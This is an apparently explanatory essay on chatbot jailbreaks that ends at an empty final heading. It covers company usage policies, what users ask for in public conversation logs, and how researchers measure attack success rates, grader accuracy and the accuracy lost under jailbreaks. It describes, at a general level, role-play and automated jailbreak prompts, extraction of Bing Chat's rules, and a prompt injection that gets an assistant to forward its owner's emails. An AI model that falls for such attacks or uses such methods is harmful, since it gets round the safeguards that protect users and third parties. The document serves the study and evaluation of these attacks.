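# What jailbroken chatbots produce, and the risks to users and other people

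## What a jailbreak is and what chatbots are meant to refuse

To jailbreak an AI chatbot is to get it to produce material that its maker trained or configured it to refuse. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and generate answers a word or so at a time. After this initial training, a model will reproduce much of what is on the internet, including abuse, conspiracy theories and instructions for hurting people. Companies therefore train their models further to refuse some requests, and add other safeguards. Criminals, security researchers and ordinary users have all found ways around these protections.

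A jailbreak has happened once a chatbot produces something it would ordinarily refuse, whatever the user typed and whatever they wanted it for. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, defines malicious use similarly, as a user causing an AI system to produce harmful content, disclose sensitive information or carry out other instructions that defy its safeguards. But a jailbreak need not produce anything harmful. Restricted content means any material that a chatbot's maker or the law says it should not produce, and some of it is very tame.

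OpenAI gave two mild examples in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which announced its public document on how its models should behave. In the first, the chatbot should refuse a user who asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting, but answer a shop owner who asks which methods to look out for. In the second, a developer has set the chatbot up as a maths tutor for a ninth-grader and told it to give hints and hold back the solution. If the pupil tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, it should still give only hints. Getting the full solution would be a jailbreak in the strict sense, but the only harm would be that the pupil learned a piece of algebra badly.

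A thief can also read the shop owner's answer. OpenAI acknowledged this, called it human misuse, and said it might act against the person's account. But this isn't a jailbreak, because the model gave an answer that OpenAI wants it to give. Changing a chatbot's manners isn't a jailbreak either. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can. A user who asks ChatGPT to insult them for fun is overriding a default, while a hard rule applies to a request for help making a bomb.

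### The safeguards around a model

Developers train chatbots to refuse by showing the model sample conversations in which a chatbot behaves as they want, then asking it awkward questions and correcting its bad answers. This works most of the time on plain requests. But Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told Science News in *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* that such training changes how a model expresses things and does not remove the information. OpenAI acknowledges other gaps. No training process covers every situation that millions of users will create, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. It also has only the current conversation to go on, and can rarely find out who is asking or what they will do with the answer.

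Filters are separate software that checks the text going into or coming out of the model and blocks what looks forbidden. They can catch a request that the model would have answered, but they miss requests that look innocent, and GAO notes that generative AI cannot easily tell harmless requests from malicious ones. Filters also go out of date quickly. On September 1, 2023, Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland and colleagues posted a way to detect one family of jailbreaks. By October 23, as Science News reported, another Maryland researcher and his colleagues had posted a way around that kind of detection. Filters also block people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic assures users in its *Usage Policy* that being blocked does not by itself mean they broke the rules, and it runs programs through which cybersecurity and life-science users can apply for adjusted safeguards.

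Developers act against a user's account last, often after the chatbot has already answered. According to its *Abuse monitoring* page, Google scans use of its models automatically, and staff review projects that keep showing suspicious activity. Its support page for the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says that Google will notify users of confirmed violations, and that repeat violators may lose access to its AI products or have their whole Google account restricted. Anthropic may warn, slow down, suspend or ban a user. OpenAI and Google let people appeal. A banned person can come back under another name, which Anthropic forbids but cannot entirely prevent. Outsiders have also had trouble judging how well these measures work. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that, of ten leading developers Stanford researchers examined in 2023, only three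 disclosed how they enforced their policies and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

For four years, users have found ways around these safeguards and companies have tried to block them. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users were sharing role-play prompts that got it to drop its refusals. Others got Microsoft's Bing Chat to disclose its internal rules. In July 2023 Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues automated the search for such prompts. Science News reported that prompts they had developed on openly available models also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard until the developers updated those chatbots. Developers have since blocked the best-known role-play prompt, but GAO found in December 2025 that variants still sometimes work. GAO also cited researchers who said they had got past a new system's safeguards one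 day after its release, and concluded that no current generative AI system is immune. By 2026, two of the four companies discussed below banned jailbreaking by name in their terms.

### What the companies forbid

A usage policy governs the customer, whereas the Model Spec describes the model, and the two do not match exactly. A chatbot may refuse something its maker's policy permits, or produce something the policy bans. The relevant policies are OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's policy, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and the acceptable use policy of SpaceXSI (2026). SpaceXSI is xAI's current name, and its *Terms of Service* confirm that it is the company behind Grok.

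All four companies ban the sexual exploitation of children, intimate images of real people without their consent, terrorism, fraud and hacking. They also ban bypassing their safeguards, so a user can lose their account for jailbreaking even if the output is harmless.

| Company | Policy dated | Getting round safeguards | Sexual fiction about adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Bans it, along with unsolicited safety testing | No general ban; bans sexual violence and any exposure of minors to sexual content |
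| Anthropic | Undated | Bans jailbreaking by name, unless Anthropic authorizes it first | Bans all sexually explicit content, erotic chats included |
| Google | December 2024 | Bans circumventing safety filters | Bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification; may make artistic exceptions |
| SpaceXSI | August 2026 | Bans jailbreaking by name, except for official testers and others with written consent | No general ban; bans sexual depictions of real people and the sexualizing of children |

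Beyond the bans they share, the companies' lists differ, and many of the banned uses are lawful. OpenAI bans real-money gambling, lobbying, political campaigning and academic dishonesty. Anthropic bans ranking people's bodies by size or shape, and sustained, needless cruelty toward its own models. SpaceXSI bans using Grok's output to develop competing products. A council candidate who drafts a campaign leaflet with ChatGPT breaks no law but, on a plain reading, breaks OpenAI's rules. Some restrictions also depend on the customer. OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to approved partners, and Anthropic can tailor its restrictions for governments.

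So calling a request "restricted" does not show that answering it would be illegal or dangerous. Child sexual abuse material is restricted, illegal and dangerous, while the leaflet is only restricted. Advice on extreme dieting is mostly legal to publish but can injure people who follow it, and the shop owner's list of shoplifting methods is unrestricted although a thief could use it. Laws also vary by country. Companies have their own interests to protect as well. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec names protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of three goals, alongside preventing serious harm to people (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list another revision in August 2026, mostly about teenagers, false premises and outdated guidance. A rule may exist because an answer would get someone hurt or because it would damage the company's reputation.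 The attack success rate, which is the share of restricted requests that a test counts as answered rather than refused, therefore needs careful interpretation, since a high rate on trivial requests is weak evidence of danger.

### Adult fiction as a test case

Sexual fiction about consenting adults is legal in most democracies, and bookshops sell a lot of it. A scene that counts as ordinary use on Grok, which TechSpot describes as famed for its "Spicy" mode and looser guardrails, breaches Claude's terms, even though any danger in the text is the same on both.

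OpenAI has changed its position on such material several times. The first Model Spec, in May 2024, told models not to produce "not safe for work" content. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, the company relaxed the rules to allow written erotica in appropriate contexts, calling the change a move away from "AI paternalism". That October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI delayed the launch from December to early 2026, then shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026. In September the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica, in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), reported that there was still no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotic content.

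The reasons for shelving it are a mixture. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, gives several:

- Models that engineers trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which proved hard to filter out.
- The system for estimating users' ages got about one in ten wrong, a serious problem for a feature that had to keep children out.
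- Advisers feared unhealthy emotional attachments.
- Investors saw little upside to set against the risk to OpenAI's reputation.

Most of these reasons concern somebody getting hurt, so it would be hasty to dismiss the restriction as prudishness or public relations. But they are reasons against offering the feature to hundreds of millions of people of uncertain age, and don't show that one love scene written for one adult is dangerous. A novelist who gets ChatGPT to write that scene after it has refused has jailbroken the chatbot and very probably harmed nobody.

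### What is not a jailbreak

Some chatbots produce harmful material on a plain request. This is not a jailbreak, because the safeguard was missing or did not work. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, advised parents in *Grok and @grok on X* to keep teenagers off Grok, citing weak guardrails and a range of extremely harmful content. Protections that a company announces can also fail. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) covered a Common Sense Media report that the guardrails OpenAI had promised for teenagers were not working as advertised. A person who defeats a working safeguard carries some responsibility for the result, but a company has a much weaker case for blaming the user when its chatbot simply answered, as chatbots have done in some cases of real violence.

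An uncensored model is one built or altered not to refuse requests, so users don't need a jailbreak. Many start as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer without a company account that could be suspended.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page, email or document, and the model follows them when an unsuspecting user asks for a summary or other help. Science News gives the example of hidden text that gets an AI assistant to forward its owner's private emails. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is trying to get something out of the chatbot. The companies' rules add to the confusion between the two, since Anthropic and SpaceXSI name them together and Google uses prompt injection as its example of circumventing safety protections.

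### Three routes to harm

GAO's list of harmful content includes examples of three different ways people can get hurt when a jailbroken chatbot produces dangerous material.

Some output helps a person cause harm. GAO's examples are advice on building weapons and on crimes such as cyberattacks. Someone has to understand this advice and carry it out before it hurts anyone, so the risk depends partly on whether the advice is right. It also depends on the baseline, which is what that person could have done without the jailbroken chatbot, for example with a search engine. Marginal risk is the harm expected with the chatbot minus the harm expected at the baseline. A chatbot can add to this risk without supplying secret knowledge. GAO cites an academic study in which generative AI could cut the cost of phishing (fraud by deceptive message) by more than 95 percent. Fraudsters already know how to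 write a deceptive email, but AI saves them labor.

Other output is harmful to create. A fake sexual image of a real student wrongs her even if nobody learns anything from it. She is a third party, someone harmed by an output who took no part in the conversation. It matters little here whether a search engine can find similar images, because their existence doesn't lessen the harm to her.

Output can also harm the person who reads it. GAO counts content that helps users harm themselves among these harms, and adds that a system can do damage inadvertently by failing to discourage a user's interest in self-harm. The attachments that worried OpenAI's advisers are another risk to the user. Account bans are an awkward safeguard against these harms because the person banned is the one at risk.

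A single output can cause harm in more than one way. The fake image harms the student by existing, and whoever made it can also use it to blackmail her.

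## What people ask for and what they get

Users and researchers have got chatbots to produce most kinds of material that the companies restrict. This material ranges from romance fiction to content that could help someone commit murder, so the risk depends largely on which kind people want.

### The kinds of material

Sexual writing has a large and persistent audience. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) looked at Reddit posts by users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. The company has restricted its chatbots' replies over the past few years, presumably because so many of its users are minors. A few users were annoyed that chatbots kept steering them into sexual role-play, but far more were frustrated by too little sexual content, and some asked other users for help with jailbreaking. People also build chatbots for sexual role-play. *When Generative AI Is Intimate,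 Sexy, and Violent* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied ones that users had made on the site FlowGPT. Most sexual fiction about invented adults doesn't lead to harm by any of the three routes. That changes if the content depicts a child or a real person, as fake sexual images do, or if the user comes to depend on the chatbot.

Hateful text can harm the person it is aimed at, and extremist text can help a group find recruits. In July and August 2023, researchers put ten extremist requests to five chatbots, with and without jailbreaks, and collected 2,250 answers. The chatbots gave a relevant answer 50 percent of the time with a jailbreak and 49 percent of the time without one. The subject of the request mattered far more, with requests for polarizing or emotional content succeeding 87 percent of the time and requests for help with recruiting 21 percent. Any relevant answer counted as a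 success, however vague, and the models are now very old. Still, the results suggest that a jailbroken chatbot might have given some of the same answers without the jailbreak.

Instructions for violence, weapons or drugs can help someone act, as can malicious code. The newest public counts come from *sharetrawl*, a collection of 244,484 conversations that people had published online, last updated in September 2026. AI models sorted 1,099 of the conversations under illicit activity, 503 under violence, 483 under cyber misuse, and 326 under chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. These counts do not measure how many of the answers would have worked. Fraud scripts also help people act, mainly by saving them labor, as in the phishing study that GAO cited.

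False health claims can injure people who believe them, often people who never used the chatbot. Researchers test chatbots by asking them to write medical disinformation, and the results vary widely by product. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* found that Claude and ChatGPT resisted every type of prompt, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial weaknesses. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote nearly all the medical disinformation requested. The most resistant model in that study, an OpenAI model running in Microsoft's Copilot, refused 15 of 50 requests over four rounds of attempts and wrote the other 35.

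Chatbots can become more or less willing to write health disinformation over time. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an earlier test in which Copilot at first refused to write it but no longer refused 12 weeks later. ChatGPT wrote disinformation in that test but fully resisted in the later six-chatbot evaluation. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but old results are clearly a poor guide to current products.

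In the 2023 extremism tests, chatbots gave relevant answers to requests about disinformation 52 percent of the time, though some of those answers only described in general terms how disinformation campaigns work.

Revealing private facts about a named person can wrong that person and can also help a stalker. The models that sorted *sharetrawl* put 2,253 conversations under privacy and 4,057 under defamation, although the privacy label may include users who exposed their own details. If reproducing copyrighted text harms anyone, it harms the authors and publishers whose work the chatbot copies. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered varying amounts of copyrighted books from four chatbots, two of which needed no jailbreak.

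### What early users asked for

Companies have the best records of what their users want, but they publish little about restricted material. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) point out that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic content. They doubt that the companies are being forthright, because so much erotic content appears elsewhere. Outsiders have to rely on conversations that users agreed to share or chose to publish.

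Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, released a million conversations from a free website where visitors could chat with 25 models between April and August 2023. They took a random sample of 100,000 English conversations, had software group the prompts into 20 topics, and judged three of the topics unsafe. These were erotic stories, sexual role-play, and toxic behavior toward different identities, and together they made up about a tenth of the sample. Hi-Network's *Nearly 10% of people ask AI chatbots for explicit content* (2023) reported this as a share of people, but the sample counted conversations, and one of the three topics was not mainly sexual. The article fairly noted that some of the "unsafe" examples resembled the erotic fiction that bookshops sell.

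Across the full million conversations, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 54,427, about 5 percent. It marked 33,968 of them as sexual and 863 as concerning self-harm. The software missed many others. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combined human labels with automatic screening on 10,166 prompts from the same project. It classed 7.18 percent as toxic, meaning abusive, sexual or otherwise undesired, and 1.78 percent as jailbreak attempts. OpenAI's software caught only about 12 percent of the toxic prompts.

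Many of the flagged conversations were not really jailbreaks. Nearly half of the million conversations were with Vicuna-13B, an open-weight model without safety training. The software flagged the user's text in 15,925 of those and the model's text in 13,463. Zheng and colleagues called these jailbreak attempts and successes, but a person who asked Vicuna for an erotic story and received one had not bypassed any safeguards. For GPT-4, which did have safeguards, the software flagged the user's text in 368 conversations and the model's text in 109.

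WildChat is the other widely used collection from this period. Its creators paid for access to OpenAI's models and let people use them for free if they agreed to have their chats published. Zhao, Ren and colleagues described the first 650,000 conversations, from April to November 2023, in *(INTHE)WILDCHAT*. In the abstract, they attributed most of the potentially unsafe use to people trying jailbreak prompts copied from the internet, and put the prompts' success rate with ChatGPT at more than 70 percent.

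The counts published in that paper do not establish its abstract's claim that jailbreaks lay behind most of the unsafe use. The paper lists the seven most prominent shared prompts, with success rates from 16 to 71 percent and an average of about 52 percent when weighted by how often people used each one. A success meant only that one of two moderation programs flagged the reply. The seven prompts appeared 9,845 times, whereas the two programs together flagged roughly 178,000 user messages. The claim could still be true, because one jailbreak prompt can set up a long conversation and other prompts were circulating. Three of the seven prompts had names advertising erotic or "not safe for work" material, and they accounted for about two thirds of the uses.

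*WILDCHAT* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) expanded the collection to a million conversations and kept the list of prompts, but dropped both claims from the abstract. OpenAI's software classified 88.5 percent of the toxic user messages as sexual. The share of the chatbot's replies that were toxic fell sharply after June 2023, which the paper attributes mainly to an OpenAI model update that month.

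VICE reported that a Washington Post analysis of nearly 200,000 English chatbot conversations found requests for sexual content in only 7 percent and requests for homework help in 18 percent.

### Newer collections

A later, larger version of WildChat runs to July 2025. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the public release holds 3.2 million conversations, after the creators removed 1.54 million toxic ones, about a third of the full set. Anyone who studies only the public release will therefore find far less restricted material than users requested.

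*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had made public, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. The share button on these services creates a public web link, and web archives keep many of these links. OpenAI's software flagged 2.9 percent of user messages, compared with about 6 percent in WildChat. It flagged 6.3 percent of Grok's replies, 2.9 percent of ChatGPT's and 1.8 percent of Perplexity's. On all five services, users who wrote more toxic messages tended to get more toxic replies.

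*sharetrawl* extends ShareChat to nine services. Its maintainer lists 104,778 of the conversations under 2026, but some may be older because undated conversations are listed under the year they were collected. A cheap AI model screened each conversation, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, scored those that passed. They flagged 14,998 conversations, or 6.15 percent. The maintainer also had the stronger model check 2,000 conversations that the cheap one had rejected, and it flagged only one. This suggests that the screening misses little, but the check compares one AI model with another, not with human judgment.

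The mix of categories is very different from 2023. The table shows each category's share of the flagged conversations, and a conversation can fall into several categories.

| Category | LMSYS-Chat-1M (2023) | sharetrawl (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | No such category | 84% |
| Sexual | 62% | 13% |
| Harassment and hate | 39% harassment, 7% hate | 16% (joint label) |
| Privacy | No such category | 15% |
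| Violence | 17% | 3% |
| Self-harm | 2% | 5% |
| Cyber misuse | No such category | 3% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | No such category | 2% |

Part of the change comes from how the text was labeled. The OpenAI software used in 2023 sorted text into sexual content, harassment, hate, violence and self-harm. It had no category for hacking, fraud or false claims, so a polite request for malicious code could pass unnoticed. The new misinformation figure of 84 percent does not separate users who asked for a falsehood from chatbots that got something wrong, so it does not measure how many people were trying to deceive somebody.

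The older logs do contain a lot of sexual content. Gupta and colleagues used a separate AI model to sort 573,453 English conversations from WildChat, and it classed 10 percent as sexually explicit. The true share may be higher, because when they checked the model against their own reading of 300 conversations, it had missed about three in ten of the explicit ones. The figure in sharetrawl is more likely low because few people publish their own erotica under a share link.

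Jailbreaks are rare in these conversations. The models labeled 1,173 conversations in sharetrawl as jailbreaks, or about one in 200. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) examined sources where one would expect more jailbreaks, including logs from the AI Village at DEF CON, a hacker conference. In a sample that the researchers read by hand, most conversations were general-knowledge questions or tests of what the system could do, not jailbreak attempts.

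### Who and what the samples leave out

None of these collections is a fair sample of chatbot users. WildChat's users found it on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, so they were probably more technical than average. They didn't need an account, which may have attracted people who wanted to try prohibited requests without risking the loss of an account. ShareChat and sharetrawl have the opposite bias. Yan and colleagues suspect that people share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable, and the maintainer of sharetrawl adds that people share what is funny or outrageous. A person planning a crime has good reason to avoid both kinds of collection.

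A few very active users can also distort the totals. Gupta and colleagues found that, among people who used WildChat for fiction, 2 percent produced more than 80 percent of the conversations. Some requested variations of the same story for months. Counting only one conversation per user cut the share of fiction from 34 percent to 7.1 percent. The later WildChat has the same problem. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) excluded every conversation that mentioned four characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club* to remove one prolific user.

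So "10 percent of conversations" cannot mean 10 percent of people. The distinction may not matter much for sexual fiction, but it would matter a lot for weapons, because 300 requests from one curious student are a very different problem from one request each from 300 people.

The models in the older logs are also out of date. About three quarters of the conversations in the 2024 version of WildChat used GPT-3.5, and even in the later public release, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini account for 90 percent of conversations. These logs are still decent evidence of what people wanted, but poor evidence of what a chatbot will produce in December 2026, since developers have changed the models and the filters, and a user who expects a refusal may not bother to ask.

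Moderation software labeled 94,870 conversations in the English part of WildChat "toxic", and Gupta and colleagues classed 67,744 of them as fiction. The label can cover both a vampire romance and a threat against a real neighbor. At least one of the two programs that Zhao and colleagues used flagged 10.5 percent of user messages, but both flagged only 3.7 percent. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), another study of WildChat stories, describes prompts on the line between body humor and eroticism that human readers also find difficult to label.

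All of these problems affect comparisons between companies. The models behind sharetrawl flagged 10.4 percent of Grok conversations, 7.3 percent of Claude's, 4.1 percent of ChatGPT's and 3.5 percent of Gemini's. Grok's higher rate is consistent with its looser rules. But Claude's rate is higher than ChatGPT's even though Anthropic has the stricter policy on sexual content, most likely because different people share different things from each service.

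### What researchers test

Safety tests use a different mixture of requests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to many models so that they can compare the results. For jailbreaks, most of the questions concern serious crime. The test set in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) is typical. Its instructions call for roughly balanced variety across nine kinds of request:

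- weapons and explosives
- hacking and malware
- fraud and theft
- illegal drugs
- violence
- extremist propaganda
- sexually explicit adult content
- hazardous chemicals
- risky medical or prescription requests

Sexual content is one of the nine, but it made up most of what moderation software flagged in the two big logs of 2023. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers account for about one in 750 conversations in sharetrawl.

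This is a sensible way to build a test, because a rare request can matter far more than a common one if the answer could kill people. A developer would learn little from a benchmark made up mostly of requests for love scenes. But a high attack success rate on such a test shows what a determined person could extract, not how many people try. A model's strength on weapons questions also doesn't show how it handles everyday requests.

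The benchmarks' omissions are harder to defend. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) combined three widely used benchmarks, HarmBench, AdvBench and StrongREJECT, and added 30 original prompts because none of the three had a category for privacy or for suicide and self-harm. A chatbot could do well on all three and still give dangerous advice to a suicidal user. In sharetrawl, privacy and self-harm each turn up more often than hacking.

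The rarity of the worst requests is only partly reassuring, because so many people use chatbots. ChatGPT alone had more than 700 million weekly users by mid-2025, as Yan and colleagues note. If one user in 100,000 asked for help with a serious weapon in a given week, to use an invented share, that would be 7,000 people. If one in ten of them got an answer that would work, 700 people a week would have one. If one in 1,000 of those meant to use it, there would be about 36 dangerous people a year. These last two shares are also invented, and a tenfold error in any one of the three would turn 36 into about 4 or 360. Researchers can use existing logs to estimate roughly how often people ask, but not how many answers would work or how many of the people asking mean to act.

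## How accurate and usable the answers are

A jailbroken chatbot's answer to a forbidden question may be too vague to act on, wrong, or made up, and an invented step in a set of instructions reads much like a real one. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used 330 answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had given to harmful requests under various jailbreaks. None was a refusal, but human reviewers had counted only 73 as successes.

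Some published jailbreaks produce little except useless answers. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examined one that its inventors said had worked on GPT-4 43 percent of the time. The inventors had published the opening of an answer that appeared to be bomb-making instructions. Souly and colleagues ran the jailbreak and read the full answers, which were mostly vacuous or incoherent and contained no usable information about explosives.

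### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers usually sum up a jailbreak with its attack success rate. They take a list of forbidden requests, put each one to a model under the jailbreak, and have a person or (far more often) a program grade the answers. Then they divide:

attack success rate = requests with at least one successful answer ÷ requests tested

If 40 out of 50 requests get a successful answer, the success rate is 80 percent. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this is a share of requests, not attempts, so a researcher can raise it by allowing more attempts per request. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A jailbreak that works on 1 percent of attempts has a success rate of 1 percent with one attempt per request,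 about 60 percent with 90 and 98 percent with 392.

The last figure comes from a paper, examined by Chouldechova and colleagues, that reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own method and 31 percent for a rival. The paper's method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the rival had one. A determined criminal can also try many times, so allowing many attempts isn't unfair in itself. But the criminal then has to pick out the good answer from hundreds of bad ones, which is hard for someone who needed the chatbot's help.

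Results also depend on which requests are tested. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from another large comparison, in which models had answered between 31 and 52 percent of them without any jailbreak. One request asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were plainly fine.

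### How well automatic graders agree with people

The crudest grading programs search an answer for stock refusal phrases and count the jailbreak as successful if they find none. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared this check with two stricter graders, using eight jailbreaks, 50 requests and three small open-weight models. The jailbreak that ranked first under the phrase check had 144 successes in 150 cases, or 96 percent. An AI model that scored the same answers for quality counted only four successes, or 2.7 percent, which ranked that jailbreak last of the eight.

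They found the reason when they read some of the answers. In 31 of 50 cases, one of the models had only restated the request. When asked for a letter making false accusations to somebody's employer, it replied with a one-sentence description of such a letter, which contained no refusal but was useless.

Allowing many attempts makes bad grading worse, because each attempt is another chance for the grader to make a mistake. When Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 answers to each request from an old model, Llama 2, the phrase check counted a success on every request and the quality grader on half. One of the researchers read the answers and put the figure at about 42 percent. The two lower figures are rough too, because the researcher's count was informal and nobody had validated the quality grader for this use.

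Souly and colleagues built their grader, StrongREJECT, to deal with empty answers. It scores a refusal as 0. It gives any other answer two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing it is, then rescales both to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. To test the grader, they paid five people to rate 1,361 answers on the same 0-to-1 scale. On average, the phrase check scored answers 0.48 higher than people did, while StrongREJECT scored them 0.01 higher. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase check also tended to give higher scores to the jailbreaks that people rated lower.

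Most researchers now use AI models as graders, and the evidence on how well these work conflicts. Mu tested six of them against human judgments and found that the best agreed with people on 92 percent of answers in the first collection and 95 percent in the second. StrongREJECT came second on both. But only 73 of the 330 answers in the second collection were successes, so a program that answered "failure" every time would have been right 78 percent of the time. The weakest grader was right on 85.5 percent, but people disagreed with more than a third of the answers it called successes.

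*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers and tested four graders on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The graders did little better than chance. Having several of them vote did not help much, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label. One of the four was also tested in Mu's study, where it agreed with people on 88 percent of the first collection. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, its accuracy was as low as 45 percent for some combinations of model and method.

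Much of the gap probably comes from how the answers were chosen. Another automatic grader had already marked all 6,642 as harmful, so few easy cases, such as plain refusals, remained. The result shows that graders are poor at catching each other's false alarms, and doesn't mean that they are wrong about half of all answers. False alarms still matter because they inflate the success rate. When the researchers corrected for them in one comparison, the jailbreak with the highest reported rate had the lowest. But their correction can only lower a rate, because nobody labeled the answers that the first grader had marked as harmless, some of which may have been successes.

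These errors can also make one chatbot look safer than another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two chatbots each have a true jailbreak success rate of 50 percent, and the grader is 80 percent accurate on both. If the grader tends to miss successes on the first chatbot and count failures as successes on the second, the measured success rates are 46 and 60 percent.

### Convincing answers can still be wrong

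Even a grader that agreed perfectly with people might not measure accuracy. The labelers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model had complied with the request, so they could count malicious code as harmful even if it would never run. StrongREJECT scores answers on whether they are convincing, and a false answer can be convincing.

Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tested methods for judging whether a jailbreak succeeded on 154 answers in which models had responded to a harmful request with deliberate errors instead of refusing. StrongREJECT counted 95.5 percent of these answers as successful jailbreaks, and four other methods counted between 57 and 82 percent. The researchers also rearranged the steps of 137 ordinary how-to guides into an order that could not work. StrongREJECT changed its verdict on 1.5 percent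 of the guides it had approved in their original order.

Wu and colleagues' grader splits an answer into steps, checks each against a web search, checks their order, and then scores how far somebody could get by following the answer. On three of four public benchmarks, it rejected between 22 and 51 percent of the sampled answers that earlier graders had called successes. But it still passed 42 percent of the deliberately wrong answers, although Wu and colleagues did not confirm that every one was in fact wrong. A web search also can't easily confirm a correct answer that is hard to find online, so this kind of check may reject the information that would add most to what a search engine offers.

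### The jailbreak tax

Only an expert can grade a real answer about weapons, and even an expert can't tell whether the model would have answered better without the jailbreak. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

They used 1,000 school math problems, harder competition problems, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biology related to biosecurity. They first measured how many a model normally got right. Then they instructed or trained it to refuse the whole subject, applied eight jailbreaks, and marked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the refusals Anthropic had already trained into it. They rewrote the math problems to be about subjects such as bombs and drug trafficking, without changing the arithmetic, and the model refused 93 percent of them. To check whether the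 odd wording alone caused mistakes, they also wrote matching versions about unicorns and magic potions.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

Accuracy under the jailbreak covers only the questions that the model answered, so the tax is separate from the attack success rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model normally gets 90 percent of questions right. Under a jailbreak, it answers 80 percent of them and gets 60 percent of those answers right. The tax is (90 − 60) ÷ 90, or one third. The attack success rate is 80 percent, but only 0.80 × 0.60, or 48 percent, of all questions get a correct answer. A second jailbreak that got answers to only 55 percent of questions but did not reduce accuracy would produce slightly more correct answers, at 49.5 percent.

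Real jailbreaks vary widely in how much they reduce a model's accuracy. The worst one cut accuracy in math by 92 percent. The middle-sized version of Meta's Llama 3.1 normally solved about 94 percent of the school problems, but one jailbreak reduced that by 91 percent, to roughly 8 percent of those it answered. Other methods barely lowered accuracy, which shows that the loss came from particular jailbreaks and not from the refusal training. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, methods that got an answer more than 99 percent of the time reduced accuracy by up to 26 percent. In one reworded problem, a jailbroken model set out detailed working but arrived at 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20.

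Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how much it reduced accuracy. Souly and colleagues had earlier found that the methods that best overcame refusals tended to lower GPT-4o's score on ordinary exam questions. The two studies used different jailbreaks, so both results may hold, but neither shows that accuracy can be inferred from a jailbreak's success rate. In Nikolić and colleagues' tests, harder problems did not consistently lead to a greater loss of accuracy, and the loss was about as large on the largest Llama 3.1 model as on the smallest.

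### Stronger models lose less

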